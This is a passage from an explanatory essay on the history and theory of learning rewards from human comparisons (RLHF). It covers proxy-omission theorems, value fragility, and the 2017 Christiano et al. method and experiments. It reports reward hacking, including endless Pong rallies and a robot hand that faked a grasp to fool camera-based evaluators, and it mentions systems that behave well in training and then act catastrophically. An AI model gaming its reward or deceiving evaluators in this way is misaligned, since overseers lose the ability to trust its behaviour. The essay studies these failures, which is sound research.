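The claim that optimisers exploit omissions has the most rigorous support. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The robot keeps changing the world to raise the proxy.

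Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content, and the well-being of the community. The true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers may add up to at most 100, which stands for users' limited attention and the limited space on the page. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers choose to put only revenue and engagement into the proxy, which here is the sum of those two. With an invented starting point, the arithmetic looks like this:

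| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Later | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later still | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, because diversity is plentiful and revenue is scarce. Each unit of diversity the robot gives up yields about seven units of revenue. By the third row, it yields only a seventh of a unit. The proxy gives diversity no weight, so the robot keeps trading it for revenue until none is left. By then the proxy has risen sevenfold, but the designers are worse off than at the start.

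Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever this process converges, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could still reduce an omitted attribute to raise its proxy score, so the process would not have converged.

In the website example, the damage stops at 14.1 because attributes are squared in the budget, so a negative value uses it up just as a positive one does. The paper's main theorem removes this limit by assuming that lowering an attribute always frees resources. It also assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and that some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. Under these assumptions, optimising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute and rewards more of every attribute it includes eventually drives true utility below any given level. This holds for every starting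 point and every optimisation algorithm.

The harm comes only eventually, so an engineer who stopped the robot at the second row would have the best outcome available. The paper also offers fixes for cases where nobody knows when to stop. If the robot can hold the unmentioned attributes constant, it can't do this kind of harm, although in the example it couldn't do any good either, because the starting point already uses the whole budget. Alternatively, a person can keep replacing the proxy. Suppose the robot first optimises revenue plus diversity and holds the other two attributes constant. Both go to 5, and the true utility rises to 18. It then does the same with engagement and well-being, and the utility reaches its optimum of 20, even though each proxy was incomplete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a schedule like this works under their assumptions, but it requires someone who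 can freeze everything else and who knows which attributes matter most at each step.

This is an argument against optimising a fixed, partial goal for too long. Hand-coded rewards are partial, but engineers revise them, usually after a bad training run. A learned reward can be partial too, and engineers can freeze it. DeepMind reported reward hacking in the 2017 system when human feedback stopped too early, which fits this model well.

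### What follows for learned rewards

Value complexity favours learning values over hand-coding them. MIRI's technical agenda explained why with an analogy, which Barnett quotes from the 2017 version. It is implausibly difficult to directly program a rule that identifies cats in images, but people can build a system that learns to identify them from examples. Similarly, a system might learn complex human intentions from training data even though nobody can program them. *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2011), a short conference paper responding to proposals for simple designs for a safe superintelligence, had already recommended "detailed learning of and inheritance from human values" as the starting point.

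Fragility alone gives no reason to prefer a reward model. If slightly wrong goals are disastrous under strong optimisation, a slightly wrong network is as disastrous as a slightly wrong formula. Reward models can also leave things out. Someone comparing two pages of recommendations can judge how interesting they are, but can't see how they will affect the community over the next year. A reward model trained on such choices could therefore omit well-being, as the website's formula did. *Complexity of value* mentions the risk that the training examples lack the distinctions needed to determine the last 50 of the 1,000 bytes.

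Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, apply a formal version of the fragility argument to hand-coded and learned rewards alike. They compare two ways of being ignorant. A humanoid robot running a random control program falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that skilfully maximises a random goal may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between these two levels. Their theorem gives the least information about people's true preferences that a proxy must carry if a highly capable agent is to stay above the threshold:

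$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\;d_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^{\dagger})\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\right)$$

The left side is the number of bits the proxy $\hat r$ carries about the true reward $r^*$. $V^\dagger$ is the safety threshold, and $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the average and spread of the true reward when the agent optimises the best goal anyone could choose without any information. $\mathrm{Bern}(x)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $x$, and $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how different two such coins are. The number $p$ is an upper bound on the probability that the agent can bring about any particular outcome. If $p$ is tiny, most safe outcomes will be unreachable, so the proxy has to identify many safe outcomes.

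With an invented threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.01 for $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$, and $p$ at one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit, so a proxy learned only from such choices would need at least that many, compared with about 900 for the backflip. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

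The theorem's weak point is its assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under this assumption, an agent that learns an explosion is bad learns nothing about a slightly larger explosion. Learning from examples works only where the assumption fails. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes, where the agent generalises perfectly within a group and not at all between groups. They argue that the bound would still be huge, but they assume that the outcomes in a group are equally attainable in every environment, and they leave other forms of generalisation to future work. The theorem therefore does not prove that RLHF must fail.

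They also prove a more hopeful result, that however little information a designer can supply, some proxy combined with some limit on optimisation does better than acting in ignorance. In RLHF, the penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained model is a limit of this kind.

### How wrong, and how strongly optimised

The website example also shows that the loss of value depends heavily on the type of error. Suppose a learned reward includes all four attributes but gets the weights wrong, with 1.2 for revenue and engagement and 0.8 for diversity and well-being. An agent that fully maximises this reward ends at about 5.9 each for revenue and engagement and 3.9 each for diversity and well-being, for a true utility of 19.6 out of a possible 20. Weights that are off by 20% therefore lose only 2% of the value, compared with a 29% loss when two attributes are left out.

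Grace's doubts about fragility depend on this difference. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith credits her with pointing out that Yudkowsky's examples involve rather specific kinds of slight error, which leave something out entirely, such as boredom or consciousness. Grace compares this to describing a face from scratch and forgetting the nostrils. A network that has learned from many photographs may get faces subtly wrong but is unlikely to forget nostrils. She also questions the assumption that an AI takes over suddenly and keeps its first goals forever. If AI systems gain influence gradually while people keep correcting them, the outcome depends on whether the corrections keep up, which conceptual analysis cannot settle.

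One reply to Grace is that an optimiser searches for whatever scores highest, including odd inputs on which the network is badly wrong, rather than sampling typical faces. Researchers have since measured this effect in reward models. Carlsmith considers a general form of the reply, known as *extremal Goodhart*, the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for fragility. Two measures of value may agree in familiar cases but diverge in the much larger space that extreme optimisation searches. The outcome that scores best on the wrong measure may then be no better, by the right measure, than one picked at random.

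Carlsmith does not find this argument conclusive, because someone still has to show when and why the agreement breaks down. The argument may also prove too much, since it implies that two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure would each have to regard the other's ideal universe as almost worthless. Carlsmith thinks plenty of people, given that kind of power, would do far better than a machine that fills the universe with paperclips. If he is right, some differences in values would not ruin the outcome even under extreme optimisation.

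For the same badly written wish, the likely outcome also depends on the strength of the optimisation. The Outcome Pump multiplies the odds of each future by that future's chance of escaping a reset. Suppose that without the pump, firefighters would bring the mother out safely 100,000 times as often as an explosion would throw her out. If the pump favours the explosion by a factor of 100, because the explosion carries her further, a safe rescue is still 1,000 times as likely. If the pump favours the explosion by a factor of a billion, the explosion is 10,000 times as likely as a safe rescue.

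Carlsmith has raised the same question about AI systems that try to be helpful, harmless and honest but have learned slightly wrong versions of those ideas. Maximising paperclips diverges from promoting human welfare almost at once. It is much less clear how much optimisation, and in what circumstances, would make a slightly wrong assistant behave radically differently from a good one. This seems to be the most important open question about fragility, since the goals engineers now train into assistants are much more like Carlsmith's example than like paperclips.

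### Did GPT-4 refute the argument?

In October 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was answering ethical questions sensibly for millions of people, Barnett argued that MIRI should lower its estimate of how hard alignment is. He acknowledged that MIRI had never expected AI to be unable to understand human values. His argument concerned what MIRI called *value identification*, the problem of producing an explicit function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. Developers would have open access to such a function, whereas an AI might understand human values but lie about them or stay silent. Barnett thought that GPT-4 came close to providing this function, and that developers would soon be able to ask a successor whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's. He read the complexity argument as showing only that AI has to learn human values because nobody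 can hardcode them, and as little evidence about whether alignment is hard.

Barnett anticipated the reply from Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, that an AI can know what humans value without caring about it. MIRI's agenda had illustrated this with contraception. People understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they use contraceptives anyway. Soares has said that the alignment problem is mostly about pointing a powerful mind at any target at all, and much less about choosing the target. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note at the top of his burning-building essay to say that people were misrepresenting it. He wrote that its point was how complex a thing one has to get a superintelligence to *want*, and that he had never meant that a superintelligence couldn't predict human values. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to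 handle language at the level of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, and said that this was an update to some of their models.

Barnett seems to have the better case about what MIRI used to say. His post quotes a 2017 talk in which Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares said the first difficulty was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cares about. Soares treated this specification problem as serious, alongside the problem of getting a machine to pursue the objective at all.

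Barnett defines the goal of value identification as a function that someone could *optimise* safely. His evidence that GPT-4 comes close is that it gives reasonable answers to questions people ask. But an optimiser would select strange outcomes because the model rates them highly, and good answers to ordinary questions are only weak evidence that those ratings would be right.

Nobody in this dispute defends writing human values by hand, and by 2011 Yudkowsky had recommended learning them instead. So the theorists had a reason to abandon hand-coding at least six years before the comparison experiments. But his recommendation applied equally to learning from demonstrations, books or observed behaviour, and he gave no algorithm that an engineer could run. Christiano and colleagues also worried about goals that people can't state, and in 2017 they had a training method that worked on a simulated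 robot.

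## Learning a reward from human comparisons: the 2017 method

People can teach a machine a goal without a formula by demonstrating the behaviour for it to copy. This doesn't work for Hopper, because nobody can demonstrate a backflip with a one-legged robot's joints, but people can still tell a good attempt from a bad one. By 2017, researchers had been building systems that learn from such judgments for at least eight years, and those systems already used most of the ideas that Christiano and colleagues used.

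### Earlier systems

Knox and Stone introduced TAMER in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009). A person watches the agent live and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. TAMER learns to predict the trainer's approval of each action in each situation, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't plan ahead, because the trainer is assumed to have already considered the consequences.

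Knox and Stone tested TAMER on Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it can climb out. The car acts about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for a person to judge each action separately, so TAMER spreads the credit for each key press over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

Nine people also trained agents to play Tetris. By the third game their agents cleared about 66 lines on average, a faster start than any earlier program that Knox and Stone could find. Most trainers stopped by the end of the fifth game because they thought they couldn't improve the agent further. A genetic algorithm from earlier work learned nothing in its first 500 games but cleared an average of 586,103 lines after 3,000 games. TAMER's model of approval was only a weighted sum of features that the researchers supplied, and training lasted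 only as long as someone watched.

In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) used rankings instead of approval. They had robot swarms in mind, where an expert can recognise good behaviour by the whole swarm but can't say what reward a single robot should get. The agent makes a complete attempt at the task, and the expert says whether it beats the best attempt so far. After about 15 answers, APRIL matched inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers a reward from an expert's demonstration.

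However, the tests used only two small problems, Mountain Car and a toy model of cancer treatment in which the agent sets drug doses over twelve months. In both, a short program stood in for the expert. In the cancer task, it preferred the patient with the lowest sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end. A clustering algorithm formed APRIL's features from the agent's sensor readings, although Christiano and colleagues describe them as hand-coded. They more fairly criticise APRIL for comparing whole attempts, which they say takes about ten times as much human time per comparison as judging short clips. Akrour and colleagues had already noted that an expert might like or dislike an attempt because of some fragment of it, and they suggested learning from fragments as future work.

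*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) describes a system that shows an expert two short fragments of behaviour from the same starting point. It picks pairs for which its current guesses about what the expert wants lead to different behaviour. The expert was again a program, which compared each fragment with what a hand-designed controller would have done, so in these experiments the system could only learn behaviour that somebody had already programmed. The system also needed a simulator that could start from any chosen situation.

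By the end of 2012, researchers had published work on learning from comparisons, using short clips and choosing queries by disagreement, but they had not combined these techniques with deep neural networks or tried them on hard tasks with real people. The reinforcement learning algorithms that Christiano and colleagues used date from 2015 (for the robots) and 2016 (for Atari). This supports tractability as an explanation for the timing, since a researcher with the same idea in 2012 would have had neither.

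Deep networks seem to have been the missing part for more than one kind of feedback. In *Deep TAMER*, a paper from September 2017, nine people each trained an agent to play the Atari game Bowling by giving live approval and disapproval. The agents used a deep network in place of TAMER's weighted sum, and after 15 minutes of training every agent scored at least as high as its trainer's average. The comparison paper had come out in June, early enough to have influenced this work, but *Deep TAMER*'s design descends from TAMER and doesn't use comparisons.

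### Three processes at once

The 2017 method maintains two neural networks, one for the policy and one for the reward model (strictly, a small group of reward models). Christiano and colleagues ran three processes side by side:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the total reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system takes pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and sends them to a person. The person chooses the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell".
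3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the person's answers.

The processes run asynchronously, so the agent keeps training when the person takes a break. The reward model supplies a reward at every step, whether or not anyone is watching. For the backflip, the person compared 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips, which amount to 45 minutes of footage. OpenAI puts the agent's total experience at about 70 hours of simulated time, so the person watched roughly 1% of what the robot did.

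The first comparisons used clips from an untrained agent, which acts more or less at random. The system then requested comparisons less often as training went on, with the rate roughly halving each time the agent's total number of steps doubled. The agent needed a usable reward early on, but it also needed later comparisons to cover behaviour it hadn't discovered at the start.

The researchers also had to choose which clips to show. They trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the answers, and averaged their outputs after putting them on a common scale. The system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept those on which the three models disagreed most. If the models give the left clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being preferred, the person's answer will show that at least one of them is badly wrong. If all three give it 70%, the answer will probably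 improve them less. Christiano and colleagues call this selection method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

### From choices to numbers

A person's answer is a choice, but reinforcement learning needs a number for every step. The bridge is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Each clip gets a strength, and the probability of choosing a clip depends on how much stronger it is than the other. In the 2017 method, a clip's strength is the sum of the rewards that the reward model $\hat r$ gives to its steps:

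$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Here $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the clips, $o_t$ is what the agent observed at step $t$, $a_t$ is what it did, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings used in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

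Training makes the actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)} \Big(\mu(1)\log \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu(2)\log \hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1]\Big)$$

where $\mu$ records the answer. It puts a weight of 1 on the chosen clip, or half on each for a tie. The system discards pairs marked "can't tell".

Suppose the reward model's rewards add up to 3.0 for the left clip and 2.0 for the right. The predicted chance that the person picks the left clip is $e^{3}/(e^{3}+e^{2})$, or 0.73. The loss is $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$ if the person picks the left clip and $-\log 0.27 = 1.31$ if they pick the right. In the second case, training raises the right clip's total relative to the left's, and eventually the right's becomes higher.

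People sometimes press the wrong key, however obvious the answer. The researchers therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. This changes the prediction to $0.9 \times 0.73 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.71$, which hardly matters here but matters a lot when the model is confident:

| Difference between the sums | Share of random answers assumed | Predicted probability | Loss if the person agrees | Loss if the person disagrees |
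|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.71 | 0.35 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 0% | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.0 |

Without the allowance for error, one mistaken click on an obvious pair would add as much to the loss as nearly eight ordinary disagreements, and training might distort the network's rewards to fit the mistake.

The network needs many comparisons to learn which moments of a clip the person liked, because each answer applies to the whole clip. If the person usually prefers clips with a strong push-off, whatever else happens in them, the network can lower the loss most easily by giving push-offs a higher reward.

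The answers also don't determine the reward's zero point. Adding 5 to the reward at every step raises the sums of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted probabilities don't change. The researchers shifted and rescaled the rewards to a standard average and spread before training the policy on them.

### Robots

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks with hand-coded rewards, which they could hide from the agent and use to measure how well it did. They compared three kinds of training. One agent learned from the hand-coded reward. Another learned from the answers of a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. The third learned from 700 human answers, mostly from contractors who had never seen the tasks and took three to five seconds to compare each pair of clips.

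Simulated tasks can reveal information about the goal even when the reward is hidden. In the standard versions of these tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over, so an agent can learn that falling matters without seeing any reward. The researchers replaced these endings with a penalty, which the agent had to learn from the human comparisons, like the rest of the reward.

With 700 answers from people or from the program, the agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward in all eight tasks, although their training was less stable. With 1,400 answers from the program, they did slightly better than with the true reward, probably because the network assigns reward to behaviour that usually comes just before success, which makes the learned reward a good shaping reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, except on Ant, a four-legged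 robot. There, human answers worked significantly better, apparently because people were told to prefer a robot that stood upright. The hand-coded reward also contained a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful.

Each human-feedback result comes from a single training run, while the other curves average five runs, so the exact differences between feedback from people and feedback from a program are weak evidence. Luck is a less likely explanation for all eight robots learning.

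In the benchmark tests, comparisons saved the researchers from coding the goal, but someone still had to decide on it and describe it. The instructions given to the contractors were close to being reward functions in English. For Hopper, which was supposed to travel to the right in this experiment, Christiano and colleagues told them to look first at how far the robot's centre moved to the right and to use its height as a tiebreaker. For Reacher, a robot arm that has to touch a dot, they told them that being near the dot for part of the clip and far from it for the rest was worse than staying at a middling distance throughout.

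### Atari games

The Atari experiments used seven games and 5,500 human answers per game. The researchers blacked out the on-screen score so that the agent could not learn to read it. Contractors played each game for five minutes before judging.

The results were more mixed than for the robots. In BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 answers from the program matched or came close to those trained on the true score. In Seaquest they came close too, but learned more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a lot but never reached that level. Human answers typically worked as well as the program's or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer of the program's answers.

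Qbert was the clearest failure. The player hops around a pyramid of blocks, changing their colours. Trained on human feedback, the agent never learned to get past the first level. It eventually came near the level of ordinary training when it learned from the program's answers, so a reward model could in principle learn the game from comparisons. The researchers suspected that clips of one or two seconds were too confusing for people to judge. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, that the system failed completely on both Qbert and Breakout. The paper does report progress on Breakout, but that progress came from training on the program's answers.

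In Enduro, a driving game, an agent trained on human feedback outperformed one trained with a similar algorithm on the game's own score. It did about as well as DQN, the algorithm from DeepMind's 2015 Atari work, which also learned from the score. A car earns points only by overtaking others, and an agent that steers at random rarely overtakes anyone, so the score gives it almost nothing to learn from. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, so their answers worked as a shaping reward that nobody had designed.

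None of these tests needed human feedback, since each task already had a reward. The researchers also trained agents to perform three behaviours that had no reward function, judging the clips themselves. The Hopper robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it. Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, learned from 800 comparisons to move forward on one leg. An Enduro agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars, even though the game's score rewards passing them, but changes in the background confused the agent. The evidence for all three behaviours is video, because there was no reward function to score them.

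### Comparing instead of scoring

The researchers asked people to compare clips rather than score each one out of ten because they found that people's comparisons were much more consistent, especially for the robots and the new behaviours. They published no measurements of this, but it is easy to see how scores could become inconsistent. A person who gives a feeble first hop 6 out of 10 has little room to reward the robot when it starts to flip, and by the five-hundredth clip has probably forgotten what a 6 meant. Knox and Stone similarly suspected that TAMER's trainers would expect more from an agent as it improved. If a judge becomes stricter, that affects both clips in a comparison, so their order usually stays the same.

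Comparisons can also be easier for a reward model to learn from than scores, even when the scores are perfect. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues gave the reward model the exact total reward of each clip and trained it to predict that number. On the robotics tasks, this worked much worse than learning from comparisons, probably because the size of the rewards varies so much. Suppose three clips are worth 1, 2 and 400. Predicting 380 for the best clip gives a squared error of 400, while swapping the values of the other two adds only 2, so training concentrates on the large value and may neglect the order of the small ones. In the Atari games, where the researchers had already reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better.

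Clip length was another compromise. People needed time to understand even a very short clip, so shortening it saved little time. Beyond a certain length, the time per clip grew in proportion to its length. The researchers aimed for the shortest length at which people no longer spent most of their effort working out what was happening. When they cut the robots' clips to a single frame, the agents did much worse with the same number of answers.

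### The endless rally

The comparison with exact scores was one of several *ablations*, experiments in which researchers remove or change one part of a system to see what it contributes. In the most revealing one, Christiano and colleagues collected all the answers at the beginning of training, fitted the reward model and then left the agent to optimise it.

In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to win them. It played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. An untrained Pong player misses most balls, so the early clips presumably showed many lost points and very few won ones. A reward model fitted to those clips would learn little except that missing the ball is bad. Once the agent stopped missing, it faced situations that the human comparisons had never covered. Leike and colleagues explain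 that in such situations the reward model has to extrapolate, and that it can overestimate the reward and lead the agent into strange behaviour.

The rallies arose because the agent's behaviour changed while the reward model stayed the same. Human error can't explain them, since all the ablations used answers from the program, which knew the true score and judged the clips it saw correctly. Collecting answers throughout training fixes the problem, because clips of endless rallies are then compared with clips in which the agent wins a point, and lose. This requires someone to keep judging clips for as long as the agent's behaviour keeps changing.

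### The hand that seemed to grasp

Continuing to ask a person for judgments doesn't help if those judgments are mistaken. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object while a person judged it through a camera. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The person couldn't judge depth from the picture and preferred clips of the fake grasp.

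In this case the reward model may have predicted the person's choices perfectly. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the high reward it gave the fake grasp. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could estimate depth, but someone first had to notice that the hand was empty. Another look from the side is enough to see that with a robot hand, but an expert could need several days to discover that evaluators had been fooled by a long report or a piece of software.

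The robotics benchmarks had a milder version of the same limitation. Their original rewards included a penalty for straining the motors, which Christiano and colleagues removed because motor forces are invisible in a video clip. People comparing clips can't take into account strain they can't see, so a reward learned from their choices won't discourage it.

A learned reward therefore relies on two proxies. The person's choice stands in for whether the behaviour is good, and the reward model's prediction stands in for that choice. In Pong the reward model mispredicted people's choices, and in the grasping task people misjudged the behaviour.

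### What people judge when they choose

The Bradley-Terry formula as Christiano and colleagues applied it assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards *inside the clip*. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people don't choose this way. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before it hits. In the other, a car that was about to crash gets away with a scrape. Only the second clip contains any damage, so the summed reward favours the first, but most people would probably prefer the second.

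They propose that people respond to *regret*, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best that the agent could have done. Write $V^*(s)$ for the highest total reward obtainable from situation $s$ onwards. If chance plays no part,

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

Suppose a crash is worth −100 and a scrape −5. The speeding car starts in a safe position worth 0, receives no penalty during the clip and ends in a position worth −100, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. The escaping car starts in a position worth −5, because a scrape is the best possible outcome. It takes the scrape and ends up safe, so its regret is −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0. The summed-reward formula gives the speeding car a 99% chance of winning the comparison, but replacing the sums with regret makes the escaping car almost certain to win.

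When chance affects outcomes, Knox and colleagues compare each action with the best one available and ignore how it turned out. By this standard, buying a lottery ticket is a mistake even if the ticket wins.

They also proved that with unlimited choices made according to regret, a learner can recover a reward function that has the same best policies as the true one. Choices made according to summed reward don't guarantee this, for instance when episodes can differ in length, because comparisons between equally long clips don't determine the reward's zero point. Suppose a robot in a maze gets −1 per step until it finds the exit. A learned reward of +1 per step fits those comparisons just as well, but under it the robot does best by never leaving. The 2017 experiments avoided this problem because the researchers had removed variable-length episodes, although they gave a different reason for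 doing so.

When Knox and colleagues collected real preferences in a small grid world, regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward, and the rewards learned with the regret model led to better policies. The Enduro result fits this, since contractors who reward a car for *approaching* the one in front are judging what the clip is leading to. But the regret model assumes that people recognise the best action when they see it, which is doubtful in tasks they don't know well. It is also harder to compute, because $V^*$ depends on the reward and changes whenever the reward model does.

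Later work hasn't settled the matter. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's choices fit the formula instead of changing the formula. When they showed people the summed reward or regret of each clip, or trained them to use one of these measures, the choices followed that measure closely. In a follow-up experiment, people had to apply their training in a new setting, and their choices there failed to follow one of the measures, perhaps because the task tired them out. Rewording the question alone helped only in some settings. Christiano and colleagues had also pushed people towards summed reward, though they didn't present it that way, by telling contractors to judge only events they saw in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got there.

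*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids the problem by comparing whole attempts, as APRIL did, although this makes it harder to tell which step deserves the credit. *SP3O* (August 2026) still describes summed reward as the assumption behind most existing work, and proposes a model partway between summed reward and regret.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the continued use of summed reward to its simplicity and the amount of research already built on it. They point out that the choice of preference model has made little difference for language models, because most RLHF treats a whole answer as a single step, where summed reward and its alternatives mostly coincide. They expect the choice to matter more as language models are trained on tasks with many steps.

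## Safety motives and affordable feedback: why researchers took up comparisons

In the Atari benchmarks, Christiano and colleagues hid the exact reward already available in the games from their agents and paid people to provide a substitute. The agents played worse as a result in several games, but the experiment makes sense as practice for tasks that have no score. The team had a practical reason to care about such tasks, since reinforcement learning would have many more uses if it didn't need a ready-made reward. They also had a safety reason, which drew on some of the theorists' arguments but not the most alarming one.

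### Complexity without fragility

The 2017 paper begins with the difficulty of writing a reward for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. Christiano and colleagues write that this difficulty underlies recent concerns about misaligned objectives, citing Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and "Should we fear supersmart robots?", a 2016 magazine article by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The paper ends with the hope that powerful systems can serve "complex human values rather than low-complexity goals".

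That last phrase plainly expresses the idea of value complexity. The idea of fragility, that a strong optimiser with a nearly right goal destroys most of what people value, is much harder to find. The closest thing to it is a weaker warning in the first sentence of OpenAI's announcement, that a system may behave badly, or even dangerously, if its designers use a simple proxy for a complex goal or get the goal "a bit wrong". Someone who believed in fragility would not be much reassured by the remedy, because a reward model fitted to a few thousand quick choices is bound to be a bit wrong too. The team judged its reward models by whether agents trained on them scored nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. That standard is reasonable if the worry is bad proxies, but far too lenient if a nearly right goal is worthless.

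In other writing, Christiano has similarly argued that an AI system that accepts correction will tend to become easier to correct over time, so designers should aim for a broad basin of acceptable outcomes rather than a narrow target. This comes close to denying fragility, at least for systems that people can still correct.

In November 2018 Jan Leike, a co-author of the comparison paper, and five colleagues published *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, which set out a research programme built on the comparison paper's method. They use the word "fragile" to describe learned rewards, since a reward model that captures most of an objective but misses the rest can lead the agent to degenerate solutions. They list this as an obstacle to their approach, not as a reason for it. They also say that full trust in a system is neither possible nor necessary, and that they want a minimal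 viable product. Both statements are hard to reconcile with a belief that losing 50 bytes out of 1,000 loses everything.

The theorists' work reached the engineers who ran the experiments and gave them a reason to have systems learn goals instead of writing the goals by hand. But the fear that an almost correct goal would be catastrophic doesn't seem to have guided their choice of method.

### Christiano's plan

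In 2023, Christiano wrote that he had held the same basic view since 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people, perhaps with AI assistance, rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and then train the system to take highly rated actions. He contrasted this with trying to write down a human utility function (a formula for how good every outcome is) or formally define some safe property, such as having little impact on the world.

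He expected simple versions of this to run into trouble and possibly fail altogether. People often can't tell what an action will lead to, and a capable system might behave well throughout training and then do something catastrophic before anyone could react. But he found it hard to interest other researchers in these problems. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical for more mundane reasons, so they saw no point in asking what would happen if it worked.

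Two earlier documents support this retrospective account. In *Efficient feedback*, an Arbital essay he wrote before the experiments, he called the expense of human interaction a serious obstacle to research on controlling AI. He explained that researchers can label a set of photographs once and train a hundred image classifiers on it. They can't reuse ratings of a system's answers this way, because another system will give different answers, and so will the same system after a week of training. Each new model needs new feedback, and may need it several times.

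The essay also contains most of the remedy. Christiano suggested training an evaluator to predict people's ratings and, in parallel, using it to train the main system. He proposed focusing human attention on the most informative cases, and he noted that comparisons might work better than scores because a scale has to become stricter as the system improves. The 2017 method used all of these ideas. Christiano wanted to make human interaction more efficient because methods that involve more of it seemed safer to him, and greater efficiency would help them compete with methods that involve less. It would also let people start experimenting.

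The other document is a set of slides from January 2017, five months before the comparison paper, in which Christiano (2017) outlined a procedure for building reward functions in stages. An expert first trains a weak agent. The two then work together, thinking for longer, to find better decisions than the expert could make alone, and the process repeats. The slides list imitation, expert feedback and inverse reinforcement learning as options for the first stage. Comparisons were therefore one possible component of a larger plan, which Christiano had before he had evidence that they worked.

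When he started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, he considered having a program give the feedback in place of a person. This would have been enough to show that an agent could learn from a practical amount of feedback. His manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that going straight to real people would be more compelling. The published experiments used feedback from both people and programs.

### The cost of a judgment

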